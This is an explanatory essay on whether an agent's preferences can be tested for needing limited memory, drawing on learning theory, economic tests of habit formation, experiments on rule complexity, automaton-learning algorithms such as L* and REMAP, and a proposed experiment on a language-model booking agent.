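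The VC bound depends on the number of hypotheses, not their simplicity, so the same number of very long programs would have the same bound. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argues that learning theory gives no reason to prefer simple hypotheses, since equally efficient "anti-Occam" algorithms could favour the most complex ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that his analysis omits key elements of Occam algorithms, which look for short hypotheses that fit the data, and that these elements rule out anti-Occam algorithms. They defend Occam algorithms as a practical basis for learning rather than as a philosophical justification for simplicity. To limit preferences, it is enough to fix a short list of hypotheses before looking at the data.

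To refute the claim using an agent's answers, a critic has to show that no program of n bits or fewer gives those answers. Running all of these programs isn't enough, because some never stop, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that will stop eventually. Description length is therefore uncomputable. Producing a short program proves that one exists, but there may be no way to prove that none does.

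Gregory Chaitin showed that this problem is unavoidable for large limits. Suppose critics have a formal system in which a computer can check proofs and every provable statement is true. A program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one showing that a particular set of answers needs more than 10,000 bits, and print those answers. If this program were 5,000 bits long, it would describe the answers in 5,000 bits, contradicting the proof. So the system can't contain such a proof for any set of answers, although all but finitely many sets need more than 10,000 bits.

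A critic may still be practically certain that no short program produces a robot's answers. If someone built the robot by tossing a coin for each of 1,000 answers, the chance that a program of 500 bits or fewer produces them is less than 1 in 2^499. But the critic needs to know that the robot was made this way.

The critic is in a better position with a limit on memory states. For any finite set of observations, a computer can try every way of assigning at most n memory states to the histories. The search always ends, though it may take a very long time.

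Description length becomes computable if it also counts running time. Leonid Levin's measure adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so under a limit of n bits, a program of length l can run for at most 2^(n−l) steps. The critic can run every program up to its time limit, which takes about (n + 1) × 2^n steps in total. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need just over a minute for a limit of 60 bits and about four million years for a limit of 100 bits.

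An analyst can also choose a language in which every program stops, such as the temporal logic that Bacchus and colleagues used for rewards. The search for the shortest formula then always ends, but some simple preferences may have no formula in the language.

### Separating goals from mistakes

An observer who knows an agent's policy exactly still has to decide which parts of it reflect the agent's goals and which reflect its mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough to make this distinction.

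They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows the environment and the complete policy, and the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. (The state may include the whole history, so this last assumption excludes little.)

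Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 for the policy's action and 0 for any other. Three strange pairs are compatible with every policy:

- an indifferent planner, which produces π whatever the reward function is, together with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, together with R_π;
- an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with −R_π.

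The theorem is that all three strange pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair. To prove it, Mindermann and Armstrong start from the shortest pair, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy, and a few simple operations turn the policy into any of the three. They assume that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that these operations add at most c bits, where c is intuitively small.

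They also show that (−p, −R) is never much more complex than (p, R). Given any reward function, the planner −p does what p would do with the negative of that function. A description of someone who skilfully gets coffee because she likes it is therefore almost the same length as a description of someone who hates coffee and always plans as badly as possible.

For history dependence, this means the observer can't tell how much of an agent's memory belongs to its preference. Any policy that relies on memory can be explained by the indifferent planner, with all the memory in the planner and a constant preference that needs no added memory, or by the greedy planner, with all the memory in the preference. These two pairs of planner and preference have nearly the same description length.

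The same difficulty arises in a more realistic case, where a courier ignores requests more than an hour old. The courier may want to serve everyone but forget old requests, or it may have a perfect memory and believe that requests should lapse. Both descriptions need a flag for each person and a rule that clears it after an hour. They differ mainly in whether that rule is part of the planner or the preference.

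Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve this. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong extend the result to Levin's measure and to a similar one that adds the running time itself. They need no new assumption for the indifferent planner, but for the greedy and anti-greedy planners they assume that the planner can read the reward function's source code. The planner can then recognize that the code contains the policy and run it directly, instead of trying every action. Limiting only the reward function or only the planner doesn't help either, because in each strange pair one of the two is already as simple as possible.

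Mindermann and Armstrong offer an informal conjecture that a reasonable account of a person is longer than the strange ones, but the theorem doesn't show this. They argue that human biases contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of questions.

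These arguments show that a reasonable account is complicated, but so is the policy. Perhaps the shortest program for someone's behaviour works by planning for that person's real goals. The strange pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because they have to contain a program for the policy. But an advantage of a few bits would depend on details of the programming language, and the reversed pair (−p, −R) would still be almost as short as the reasonable one.

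Kosoy thinks behaviour can reveal an agent's goals if the agent is sufficiently goal-directed. She had earlier conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions. The conjecture is roughly that if two goals both give a policy a high enough score, pursuing one as well as possible also achieves nearly the best result for the other. She soon added that she thought her formal statement of it was false, though another version might work.

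In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy proposes a narrower conjecture about ideal agents that use the Solomonoff prior. If the same policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, then near any given course of events, one should be a rescaled version of the other. She notes that this is also false as stated. Changing a utility function to zero for everything that follows an action the agent never takes still gives the agent no reason to take that action, so the same policy is optimal for both functions. She suggests a corrected version may be true.

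Mindermann and Armstrong look for the pair with the smallest total length, and their strange pairs come close to that minimum. Kosoy instead looks for the utility function with the greatest difference between its own length and the length of the policies needed to do as well as π. All three strange pairs then score about zero, because R_π is as long as π, and under the other two reward functions every policy does at least as well as π, including very short ones.

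But Kosoy's method assumes that agents are good at getting what they want, which rules out the planner that always does its worst. Mindermann and Armstrong call such a premise a *normative assumption*, because observation alone can't establish it. The assumption seems reasonable for a highly capable agent, but if a courier robot keeps forgetting old requests, it would lead the observer to conclude that the robot doesn't care about them.

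## Has limiting memory or complexity made theories of human choice testable?

Economists faced the same problem decades earlier, when they tried to explain habits. Someone who listens to a lot of classical music often comes to enjoy it more, which seems like a change in taste. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that economists should avoid explaining behavior by changes in taste, because an analyst who can assume such a change whenever a prediction fails can explain anything.

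They assumed instead that tastes stay the same. In their account, the listener values music appreciation, which depends on her listening time and on a stock of musical knowledge. Each hour of listening adds to the stock, and a larger stock makes later hours more rewarding by changing an input to her utility function, not the function itself.

Adding the stock, a memory variable, is a form of augmentation, so the original complaint applies to it too. Nobody observes the stock directly, so if the listener grows tired of music, an analyst can assume she has built up a stock of boredom. Felix Kubler showed in 2004 that this problem is general. If satisfaction in one period may depend in any way on consumption in other periods, no observed purchases can refute the theory unless the analyst assumes a more specific form for the dependence.

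Many economists have assumed a specific formula for how habits work and fitted it to data. When such a model fails, the problem may be the formula rather than the idea of habits.

### A memory of one quarter

*Habits Revealed* (Crawford, 2010) limits memory without specifying a formula for utility. In the basic model, a household's satisfaction in each quarter depends only on what it consumes that quarter and how much tobacco it consumed the quarter before. The utility function is the same in every quarter, and the household knows future prices and can save or borrow.

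A household's purchases can violate this model. Suppose there is no interest or discounting, and the household's other purchases never change. It buys 20 packs of cigarettes in a quarter when a pack costs €2, and 24 packs in a later quarter when a pack costs €3. A household with no memory should not do this, because it could buy the same quantities in the opposite order, 24 packs in the cheap quarter and 20 in the expensive one, and save €4.

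If the household remembers one quarter, these two purchases no longer refute the model, because swapping them also changes what the household remembers afterwards. But suppose the household bought 20, 20, 20, 24 and 20 packs over five quarters, and a pack cost €2 in the second quarter and €3 in the fourth. Buying the 24 packs in the second quarter instead gives 20, 24, 20, 20 and 20. From the second quarter on, both plans have one quarter of 24 packs after a quarter of 20, one of 20 after 24, and two of 20 after 20. They therefore give the same total satisfaction, but the second plan costs €4 less. If the household values the €4, no preference with one quarter of memory can explain what it bought.

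If the household remembers two quarters, those five quarters of data refute nothing. The same argument then requires eight quarters, with 20 packs in every quarter except the sixth, and prices of €2 in the third quarter and €3 in the sixth.

Real purchases rarely repeat so neatly. Crawford therefore also assumes that each additional unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before, which makes it possible to compare quarters with different purchases. The test splits the price of tobacco in quarter t into two parts that nobody observes:

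p(t) = a(t) + b(t + 1).

Here a(t) is what an additional pack is worth to the household at once, and b(t + 1) is what having smoked it is worth in the following quarter. For a harmful habit, b is negative. Now let x(t) list the quantities of other goods, of tobacco this quarter and of tobacco last quarter, and let v(t) list what one more unit of each is worth, corrected for discounting. For any two quarters s and t, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results must give

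(v(t) − v(s)) · (x(t) − x(s)) ≤ 0.

In words, the household must on balance have less of things when another unit is worth more. Similar inequalities apply to longer chains of quarters. For a given discount factor, a computer can check whether some way of splitting the prices satisfies all the inequalities. If no split works for any discount factor the analyst considers plausible, the purchases refute the model.

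This memory has infinitely many states, since last quarter's tobacco can be any amount. The claim is still refutable because the household forgets everything older than one quarter and because its preferences after similar amounts of smoking have to be related. So a limit can have empirical content without restricting the number of states.

### What the spending of Spanish smokers showed

Crawford applied the test to a Spanish survey that followed each household's spending for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1997. The sample contained couples in which the husband worked full time outside farming and the wife was not in the labour force. Of these 3,134 households, 2,388 bought tobacco. Crawford tested each one separately, so the test allowed their tastes to differ completely.

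A high pass rate is weak evidence for a theory if almost any behaviour would pass. Crawford therefore also ran each test on randomly generated spending. The table gives the results from the 2009 version of the paper. Its last column is the pass rate for households minus the pass rate for random spending, a measure the economist Reinhard Selten proposed for comparing theories that differ in how much they rule out.

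| Model | Households that pass | Random spending that passes | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each quarter on its own, with no planning across quarters | 97.2% | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| Planning across quarters, no memory | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| One quarter of memory for tobacco | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| Two quarters of memory for tobacco | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
| One quarter of memory for all goods | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

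Almost every household's spending fits the first model, but so would the spending of almost anyone who spent money at random. Prices varied so little that there was hardly any chance of detecting an inconsistent household.

Limiting memory to one quarter for tobacco rules out about 75% of random spending, so the limit makes the theory testable. Allowing one quarter of memory raises the share of households that pass from under 5% to about 24%, but by Selten's measure that is no better than chance. With two quarters of memory, households do better than random spending by more than 11 percentage points, but the test is much weaker because it rejects only a fifth of random spending.

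The test weakens because each additional quarter of memory gives the analyst another set of unobserved values to choose. A third quarter of memory raises the pass rate to around 95% and weakens the test again, partly because it leaves one fewer quarter to test. With two quarters of memory for tobacco and one for everything else, all but three of the 2,388 households pass. Whether a memory counts as short depends on how many quarters are observed, and once the number of remembered quarters reaches that number, no purchases can violate the model.

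The failures are also less decisive than the pass rates suggest. Crawford used national prices and an average interest rate on consumer loans, although households probably faced different ones. Among the households that failed with one quarter of memory, adjusting the interest rate by about half a percentage point was enough for half to pass. As with the courier's behaviour, a failed test shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one.

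Passing the test also doesn't show that a household has a habit. In *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, Crawford and Polisson (2013) proved that a finite set of prices, interest rates and purchases fits a model of habits if and only if it fits a model of anticipation, in which people's present enjoyment depends on what they expect to consume later. The test limits how many quarters can affect one another, but it can't show whether the influence comes from the past or the future.

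Stigler and Becker's stock can be tested in a similar way if the analyst specifies how it changes. For example, it might lose a fixed share of its value each quarter and grow by the amount consumed. If it loses everything each quarter, it equals last quarter's consumption, which gives the model with one quarter of memory. Demuynck derived conditions for a model of rational addiction that include Crawford's one-quarter conditions as a special case, and applied them to the same Spanish survey.

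### A limit that excludes nothing

Another way to restrict a theory of choice is to limit how much computing the agent has to do. Suppose a shopper must choose whole items from a long list within a budget. For some utility functions, finding the best basket is so hard that no known method can always do it in reasonable time. Real shoppers presumably can't either. One might therefore expect consumer theory to make sharper predictions if it allowed only utility functions that are easy to maximize.

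Echenique, Golovin and Wierman proved in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010) that any finite set of purchases that fits some utility function also fits one that is easy to maximize. "Easy" here means that the number of arithmetic steps grows only polynomially with the number of quantities in the problem, however large those quantities are. Restricting the theory to easy utility functions therefore doesn't rule out any additional data sets, so it doesn't make the theory more testable.

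A simple construction shows how this is possible. Suppose an observer has recorded a shopper's trips, and assume she always prefers more to less and is never indifferent between two baskets. If her purchases fit any utility function at all, the observer can use it to rank the baskets she bought. On each trip, she bought the highest-ranked basket on this list that she could afford. The observer can now describe her as follows:

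1. Given any prices and any budget, she goes down the list and takes the first basket she can afford.
2. With any money left over, she buys as many as she can of the first good in the shop's catalogue, then of the second, and so on.

On the trips already observed, this procedure gives exactly what she bought. The first step picks that basket, and the second adds nothing, because a shopper who prefers more would already have bought any further item she could afford.

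The procedure also maximizes a utility function, which ranks baskets by the best listed basket they contain. The function breaks ties by the amount of the first good, then the second, and so on, so more is always better. After a thousand trips, the shopper has to check at most a thousand baskets and then go through the catalogue once, which is easy for a computer.

This description fits because the list can get longer with every purchase, so nobody would expect it to predict the next trip well. Requiring maximization to be easy limits how fast computing time may grow as problems get larger. It doesn't limit the size of the utility function, and any finite set of purchases needs only a finite list. Similarly, a machine that stores every observed history always satisfies the requirement that an agent's memory be finite.

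A limit fixed in advance rules out some patterns of choice. For example, if description length is limited so that the utility function must have a program of at most 1,000 bits, then for any 1,001 questions, some set of answers would refute the theory. Crawford's limit works for a similar reason, because a household's memory stays at one quarter however many quarters the survey covers.

The theorem can also help defenders of consumer theory answer critics who say that people can't be maximizing utility because the calculations are too hard. *Complexity and economics* (2011), a short article on the same result, points out that the theory requires only that people's behaviour fit some utility function, which can be much easier than maximizing a particular function they are given. The result concerns consumer choice, and a limit on computation might well have observable consequences in other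 theories.

### What people pay to avoid a complicated rule

Crawford chose one quarter of memory for simplicity, not because of evidence about how much people can remember. Since the 1980s, economists have described strategies in games as finite automata and assumed that people dislike keeping track of many states. *What Makes a Rule Complex?* (Oprea 2020) tested this assumption.

The 275 participants, mostly undergraduates, followed rules such as "type x until you see a, then switch to y". A computer showed 20 random letters one at a time, and the participant had to type the correct response to each letter before the next appeared. In one version, participants instead saw all 20 letters and worked out the last response in their heads. Each person tried 14 rules, whose automata had two to four states. One randomly chosen round paid $4 if every response in it was correct.

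Oprea then measured how much people wanted to avoid each rule. In a later stage, they would follow one rule ten times. They could earn $2 with a trivial rule that required the same letter every time, or a random amount between $2 and $6 with the more complicated rule. Each person stated the smallest payment they would accept for following the complicated rule. The computer then drew the payment, and they got the complicated rule only if the payment was at least that large. Because their answer didn't affect the size of the payment, they had no reason to exaggerate. Someone who asked for $2.90 was willing to give up as much as 90 cents to avoid the rule.

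On average, each additional state added about 24 cents to this cost, and each additional transition added about 12 cents. A transition is a change of state that the person has to watch for, and Oprea counted only those in excess of the number of states. Rules that ended in a state the person never had to leave were cheaper by roughly the cost of one state. Most participants made at most one mistake in the 14 rounds, and the estimates were almost the same for people who rarely made mistakes. Participants were therefore paying mainly to avoid effort rather than losses from errors.

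The results for five of the rules show which count of states matters:

| Rule | States as worded | States in the smallest machine | Average cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type x until an a, then y for the rest of the round | 2 | 2 | $0.69 |
| Type x until a b, then y until an a, and start over | 2 | 2 | $1.00 |
| The same rule, with the cycle written out twice | 4 | 2 | $1.79 |
| Type x until the third b, then y until an a, and start over | 4 | 4 | $1.23 |
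| Type x until an a, y until a b, x until another b, y until an a, and start over | 4 | 4 | $1.73 |

The second and third rules require the same responses to every sequence of letters, so the smallest machine that can carry out either one has two states. Yet people would give up 79 cents more to avoid the longer version. Their aversion depended on the wording of the rule rather than the minimal number of states. If people were good at simplifying rules for themselves, the two amounts should have been about equal.

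The fourth rule shows the opposite effect. Its smallest machine needs four states because it must track whether it has seen no b, one b or two, and whether it has reached the y stage. People seem to have just counted to three. The rule was less of a burden than the last rule, by about as much as removing two states would have reduced it. So the number of states overstates the burden when a simple count can replace several states. As with the courier that serves ten people, a regular memory can be easier to describe, and apparently also easier to use, than its number of states suggests.

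### Costs instead of limits

These experiments measure the cost of following a rule that someone else has supplied, not how much memory a person's preferences need. Someone may care about a long history without being able to act on it. Costs also varied widely between people. About 17% of participants gave the same answer for every rule, and even after removing differences in people's average costs, the number of states explained only about a quarter of the remaining variation. Among participants who rarely made mistakes, following one of the two hardest rules ten times lowered its cost by about 48 cents, the value of two states. About half of that reduction disappeared when Oprea changed the letters in the rule.

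There is better evidence that the number of states in a rule affects what people choose. In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, Banovetz and Oprea (2023) gave people simple tasks in which the best rule was moderately complex. Most people used rules with fewer states, which often earned less. When the computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the most complex, optimal rules. This help removed the mental effort of tracking states without changing which rule was best, so that effort is probably why they had used simpler rules.

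None of this gives an analyst a natural limit on the number of memory states. A model with a penalty for each state instead predicts that people will use more memory when it earns them more. In earlier experiments on repeated games where two players can cooperate or cheat each other, most participants used one of a few simple strategies. Oprea notes that they were more likely to give up the simplest one, always cheating, when the possible gains from cooperation were larger.

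The analyst has to fix a cost in advance, just like a limit. Otherwise, whenever someone ignores a better rule, the analyst can say that the rule's states must have cost more than the rule would have earned. Oprea's estimates could prevent this because they come from a separate task, but applying them elsewhere requires a lot of extrapolation. According to a model by Yuval Salant, always choosing the best of 40 options in a list takes 39 states, while taking the first option that is good enough takes one. At the estimated price per state, finding the best option would cost about $10. If the transitions count as well, the estimate rises to nearly $80. Someone who stands to gain $30 from finding the best option should search the whole list on the first estimate but settle for a good enough option on the second, so the analyst has to choose an estimate before seeing what the person does.

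## Can the memory an AI agent's preferences need be measured?

An experimenter can restart an AI agent and run it through the same events hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a household, and so can search for the smallest memory that fits the agent's choices. Some algorithms find the smallest machine that reproduces those choices exactly, but they need error-free answers, and researchers have tried them mainly on small artificial tasks where they already knew the right machine. For today's deployed agents, it is more realistic to set a memory limit and look for choices that would require more.

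### Learning a machine by asking questions

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* finds the smallest finite automaton for a set of sequences by using answers from a teacher, who may be a person or a program. The teacher answers two kinds of questions: whether a particular sequence is in the set (a *membership query*) and whether a proposed automaton is correct (an *equivalence query*). If the automaton is wrong, the teacher gives a *counterexample*, a sequence that the automaton gets wrong.

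The algorithm keeps the answers in a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. Each cell holds the answer for that history followed by that continuation. Histories with matching rows share a state. Before the algorithm proposes a machine, the table must be *closed* and *consistent*. It is closed if adding one event to any listed history always gives a history whose row matches that of some listed history. It is consistent if any two listed histories with matching rows still have matching rows after the same event is added to both.

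Hsiung and colleagues work through an example with two possible events. It could describe a parcel-delivery robot that can wait or ring the bell at each door. A visit is good if the robot waits for any length of time, rings once and then leaves immediately. All other visits are bad.

1. The algorithm starts with the empty history and asks about visits with at most one event. Leaving at once is bad, and so is waiting and then leaving, but ringing and then leaving is good. "Ring" therefore needs a row of its own.
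2. The algorithm asks about "ring, wait" and "ring, ring". Both are bad, so both look like the empty history. It proposes a machine with two states, in which any event after a ring leads back to the start.
3. This machine wrongly counts "ring, wait, ring" as a good visit, and the teacher gives that visit as a counterexample.
4. The algorithm adds the counterexample and its earlier stages to the table. "Nothing yet" and "ring, wait" have matching rows, but one more ring makes the first visit good and leaves the second bad. A new column for "ring, then leave" separates them.

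The table now has three different rows:

| History | Leave now | Ring, then leave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Bad | Good |
| Ring | Good | Bad |
| Ring, wait | Bad | Bad |

Every other history matches one of these rows, so the algorithm proposes a machine with three states, and the teacher accepts it. No machine with fewer than three states would work, because any two of the table's rows differ. In total, the algorithm has asked about 14 different visits and proposed two machines.

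### Learning from comparisons alone

An agent's choices show which of two options it prefers, but not whether either one is good or bad. Hsiung and colleagues therefore designed REMAP, a version of L* that replaces membership queries with comparisons. The teacher states which of two sequences is better, or that they are equally good.

REMAP fills its table with letters that stand for unknown values. At the door, leaving at once and waiting first are equally bad, so both get the letter x. Ringing and then leaving is better, so it gets the letter y, with y > x. The algorithm can compare letters to check whether rows match. To propose a machine, it gives each letter a value from a known list, here 0 and 1, so that the values agree with all the comparisons so far. The rest of the run is the same as before.

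If the teacher answers correctly, REMAP always stops with the smallest machine that fits the ranking. Each wrong proposal reveals either a missing state or the true value of one of the letters, so REMAP needs at most n + v − 1 proposals to learn a machine with n states and v possible values. For the robot at the door, that is four. The number of comparisons grows no faster than mn² ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

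When nobody can check a proposed machine directly, as is often the case, the teacher can test it on random sequences and accept it if it makes no mistakes. To be 95% sure that the final machine is wrong about at most 1% of such sequences, the teacher has to test 369 of them for the first proposal and 993 for the tenth. The guarantee covers only sequences from the same source. In the experiments, random sequences had five events on average and fewer than 1% had 22 or more, so a machine could be wrong about every sequence that long and still meet the standard.

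Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks in two simulated grid worlds. In one task, an agent had to pick up coffee and mail and deliver them to a certain room. In others, it had to collect materials and make tools in the right order. They ran the algorithm 100 times on each task, and with exact checks it always found the right machine. With random checks, the share of correct machines approached 100% as the teacher tested more sequences per proposal.

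Learning from comparisons takes more questions than learning from direct answers. For a table with N different sequences, REMAP made about 0.21 × N ln N comparisons when it had exact checks. That is about 1,460 comparisons for a thousand sequences, while L* would need a thousand membership queries.

The teacher in these experiments was a program that already had the right machine. The results show that the algorithm works when the answers are perfect, and a real agent's answers would fall short in several ways:

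- REMAP assumes a complete and consistent ranking. If an agent gave the wrong answer in 5% of comparisons, 1,460 comparisons would contain about 73 errors. Asking each question nine times and going with the majority would reduce this to about 0.05 errors, if the errors are independent, but it would take 13,140 questions.
- Repetition can't prove a tie. An agent that picks each option half the time may be indifferent, or it may have a preference too slight to detect.
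- Each counterexample has to come with its true value. An agent that only makes choices doesn't provide such values, so the experimenter would have to ask it to sort sequences into classes, such as safe and dangerous.

An agent can also compare whole histories with different pasts only hypothetically. A language model can pick which of two stories it prefers, but it may choose differently when it is in one of them.

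REMAP also can't learn a preference for an unlimited running total. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) presents a later algorithm, QUINTIC, that avoids this limit by adding up the rewards outside the machine. QUINTIC has to work out the individual rewards from comparisons of totals. Suppose history g is no better than history h, but g followed by a delivery is better than h followed by a wait. The delivery must then have earned more than the wait. If g was already better than h, the comparison may not show which of the two earned more. In such cases QUINTIC guesses which rewards are equal, starting with guesses that would keep the machine small, and revises them if they turn out wrong.

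QUINTIC learned all 25 machines in its tests. It can also learn from a teacher who reveals only that a value is wrong, though learning can then take much longer. Its machines attach rewards to states, so the number of states can exceed the minimal memory. For example, the courier with one flag would need four states: one for a pending request, and three for no pending request, depending on whether the last event was a wanted delivery, an unwanted delivery or neither.

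### Inferring the machine from recorded behaviour

An observer who can't ask questions may still have records of what the agent did. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer a reward machine from an agent's policy without seeing any rewards. They assume each base state has a label, such as the name of a room. If the agent can reach the same base state by two sequences of labels, and its action probabilities there depend on which sequence it followed, the two sequences must lead to different machine states.

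One of their examples is a robot that patrols four rooms in a fixed order. From the same square, it heads for room B if it has just been to A, and for room C if it has been to B since. The observer collects all such pairs of histories, which end in the same square but lead to different moves, and gives them to a solver. The solver is a program that searches for a machine with at most n states that is in a different state after each history in a pair. If no such machine exists, the records show that n states are not enough for a machine that reads these labels. Shehab and colleagues prove that if the observer knows an upper limit on the number of states, records up to some finite length always identify the machine, apart from differences that don't affect behaviour in that environment.

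The method assumes that the agent sees the whole base state and acts optimally, with a fixed tendency to vary its actions. It therefore attributes all of the policy's memory to the preference, and it would find only one memory state for the courier that can't store requests.

If the agent doesn't see the whole base state, the number of states in the machine depends on what the machine is for. The cookie agent needs one state to predict its rewards and three to act optimally. Toro Icarte and colleagues' machine for predicting what the agent will see next has four, because it also records which room the cookie is in once the agent knows.

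Hidden facts can also increase the memory needed by a machine that is only supposed to predict rewards. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that earns a reward for entering a locked room but sees only the area it is in. When the agent tries the door, it enters and earns the reward if it has the key, and otherwise stays in the corridor. A reward machine that reads only the agent's location and action must therefore remember whether the agent has the key, even though the reward is for being in the room.

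Wu and colleagues first infer a *transition machine*, which remembers whatever helps to predict the agent's next observation. They add its state to the agent's observations and only then infer the reward machine. On a randomly generated grid of 25 by 25 squares, this greatly reduced the number of states:

| Recorded runs | States in the reward machine without this step | States with it |
|---|---|---|
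| 1,000 | 218 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 2 |

(In one place, the text gives three states instead of two for 10,000 runs.) The transition machine had seven states in each case. The two small machines have 14 combined states, almost as many as the single machine's 15, so most of the memory has moved from the reward to the description of the environment.

The environment was the same in both rows, so the 218 figure mainly reflects a lack of data. The algorithm merges states one pair at a time, and it is guaranteed to find the smallest machine only if the records are complete enough. Gold's hardness result suggests that no fast method could find the smallest machine for every set of records. An observer who infers a 218-state machine from incomplete records has therefore not shown that a smaller one would fail.

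In the example with the key, offering the agent futures instead of actions removes the effect of the hidden fact. The agent prefers "enter the room" to "stay in the corridor" whether or not it has the key.

Wu and colleagues assume that the records include the rewards and that the environment is deterministic. Neither assumption holds for most deployed agents, and an observer has at best a record of their observations and actions.

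### Machines extracted from neural networks

Other researchers have looked for memory states inside trained networks. A *recurrent* neural network stores its memory as a list of numbers that it updates at every step, and since these numbers can vary continuously, there is no obvious way to count states. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found a way to convert such a network into a finite automaton:

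1. They train a small additional network to compress the memory into a few units and then reconstruct it. Each unit can only be −1, 0 or 1, so four units allow 81 combinations and eight allow 6,561. A second small network does the same for the observations.
2. They insert both into the original network, so that all its memory and observations pass through these units. If performance drops, they train the combined network to match the original's choices.
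3. They run the result, list the combinations that occur, and merge those that make no difference to its behaviour.

Koul and colleagues first tried this on artificial tasks whose correct machine they already knew. After conversion and any further training, the networks performed perfectly in every setting except one, which reached 98%. They then converted networks that played six Atari video games. In most cases the resulting machine was nearly equivalent to the network, and for Pong, three memory states and ten kinds of observation were enough to play perfectly. In some games the network made no meaningful use of its memory, and in others it carried out a fixed routine regardless of what was on the screen.

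*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) applies the same conversion to recurrent policies regardless of how they were trained.

These machines measure the memory of a policy. In Pong, a preference for winning points needs no added memory, because each point counts the same whatever happened before. The three states may instead track things a single image doesn't show, such as which way the ball is moving.

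More recent networks show how far the two kinds of memory can differ. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent has to remember which steps were safe. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal, and a machine with one state, which has no memory, can reproduce that reward.

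Malegaonkar and colleagues compared five network designs with memory and one without. When training added a bonus for visiting new places, success rates for the designs with memory ranged from 17% to 63%, while the design without memory almost never succeeded. An observer who measured memory from behaviour would have got very different results for agents trained on the same reward.

In another version, each step off the path carried a small penalty. The penalty didn't change the best policy, but without the bonus every network stopped exploring and never reached the goal. An observer might have concluded that these agents only wanted to avoid wrong steps.

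### What is the state of a language-model agent?

None of these experiments used a language-model agent or estimated the minimal memory that such an agent's preferences need. To estimate it, an experimenter would first have to decide what belongs to the agent's state.

A language model produces each reply from its *context*, which is all the text it receives as input. The context can contain instructions, the conversation so far, documents and records of earlier actions. Unless a developer adds another form of storage, the model carries nothing else from one reply to the next.

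If the whole context counts as the base state, every preference passes, because the context already records the past. If none of it counts, a finite limit may still exclude nothing, because the context can take only finitely many forms. A context of 100,000 pieces of text, each chosen from 100,000 possibilities, can take 10^500,000 forms.

For a useful test, the experimenter has to separate the description of the present situation, which can serve as the base state, from the log of earlier events, which can serve as the history. The instructions should stay the same throughout, because they can change the preference. For example, telling a model that runs the coffee service to serve people in the order they asked would greatly increase the number of memory states needed. Any result therefore applies to a model together with its instructions.

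Notes and summaries make an agent's memory harder to measure. When a conversation becomes too long, the software may replace the older part with a summary. The agent can't respond to differences between pasts that produce the same summary, even if it would care about them. If the experimenter counts the summary as part of the present situation, the measurement leaves out the memory that the summary provides. It is simpler to use logs short enough for the agent to read in full.

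The agent can also use a log to infer facts about the present. For example, a team that used a machine yesterday may need it less today. The description of the present has to state facts like how much the team needs the machine now, or the experimenter may mistake a change in the agent's beliefs for a change in its preference.

### A test for a present-day agent

Suppose a language model manages bookings for a microscope that four teams share: Red, Green, Blue and Yellow. Its developer claims that three memory states are enough to make its preferences about bookings state-based. An experimenter could test this claim as follows:

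1. **Fix the claim.** Before the first trial, the experimenter writes down the limit of three states, the instructions, the format of the present report, the events that count as history and the result that would refute the claim.
2. **Match the present.** In every trial, two teams want today's slot. Each has ten samples left and the same deadline, and the microscope leaves for good tomorrow. The agent therefore has no later bookings to consider.
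3. **Vary the past.** There are four logs, each covering the previous four days. Every team had one slot in each log, and only the order differs, so that a different team had the most recent slot each time.
4. **Ask the same question after different pasts.** For each pair of logs, the experimenter takes the two teams that had the most recent slots and asks the agent to choose between them, once after each log. Six pairs of logs give twelve situations.
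5. **Repeat.** The agent faces each situation 40 times, always in a new conversation, which makes 480 decisions. The wording and the order of the two options vary at random. An agent that always picks the first option will then choose each team about half the time.

The claim fails if, in at least 28 of the 40 trials for each of the twelve situations, the agent gives the slot to the team that did not have the most recent one. An agent that likes teams to take turns should produce this result. The result would show that all four logs are pairwise distinguishable, which is impossible with three memory states.

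The test is unlikely to refute a true claim. If three memory states are enough, two of the four logs must leave the agent in the same state, and so with the same preference between the two teams in question. After at least one of those two logs, the agent then doesn't prefer the team that the refutation requires it to prefer. If it has at most a 50% chance of picking an option it doesn't prefer in each trial, its chance of picking that team in 28 or more of 40 trials is at most 0.8%. The refutation needs all twelve results, so the chance of a false refutation is no higher than that.

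But the test can easily miss a weak preference. An agent that favours the other team 75% of the time has about an 82% chance of reaching 28 in any one situation, but only about a 9% chance of doing so in all twelve. Detecting such an agent would take more trials per situation.

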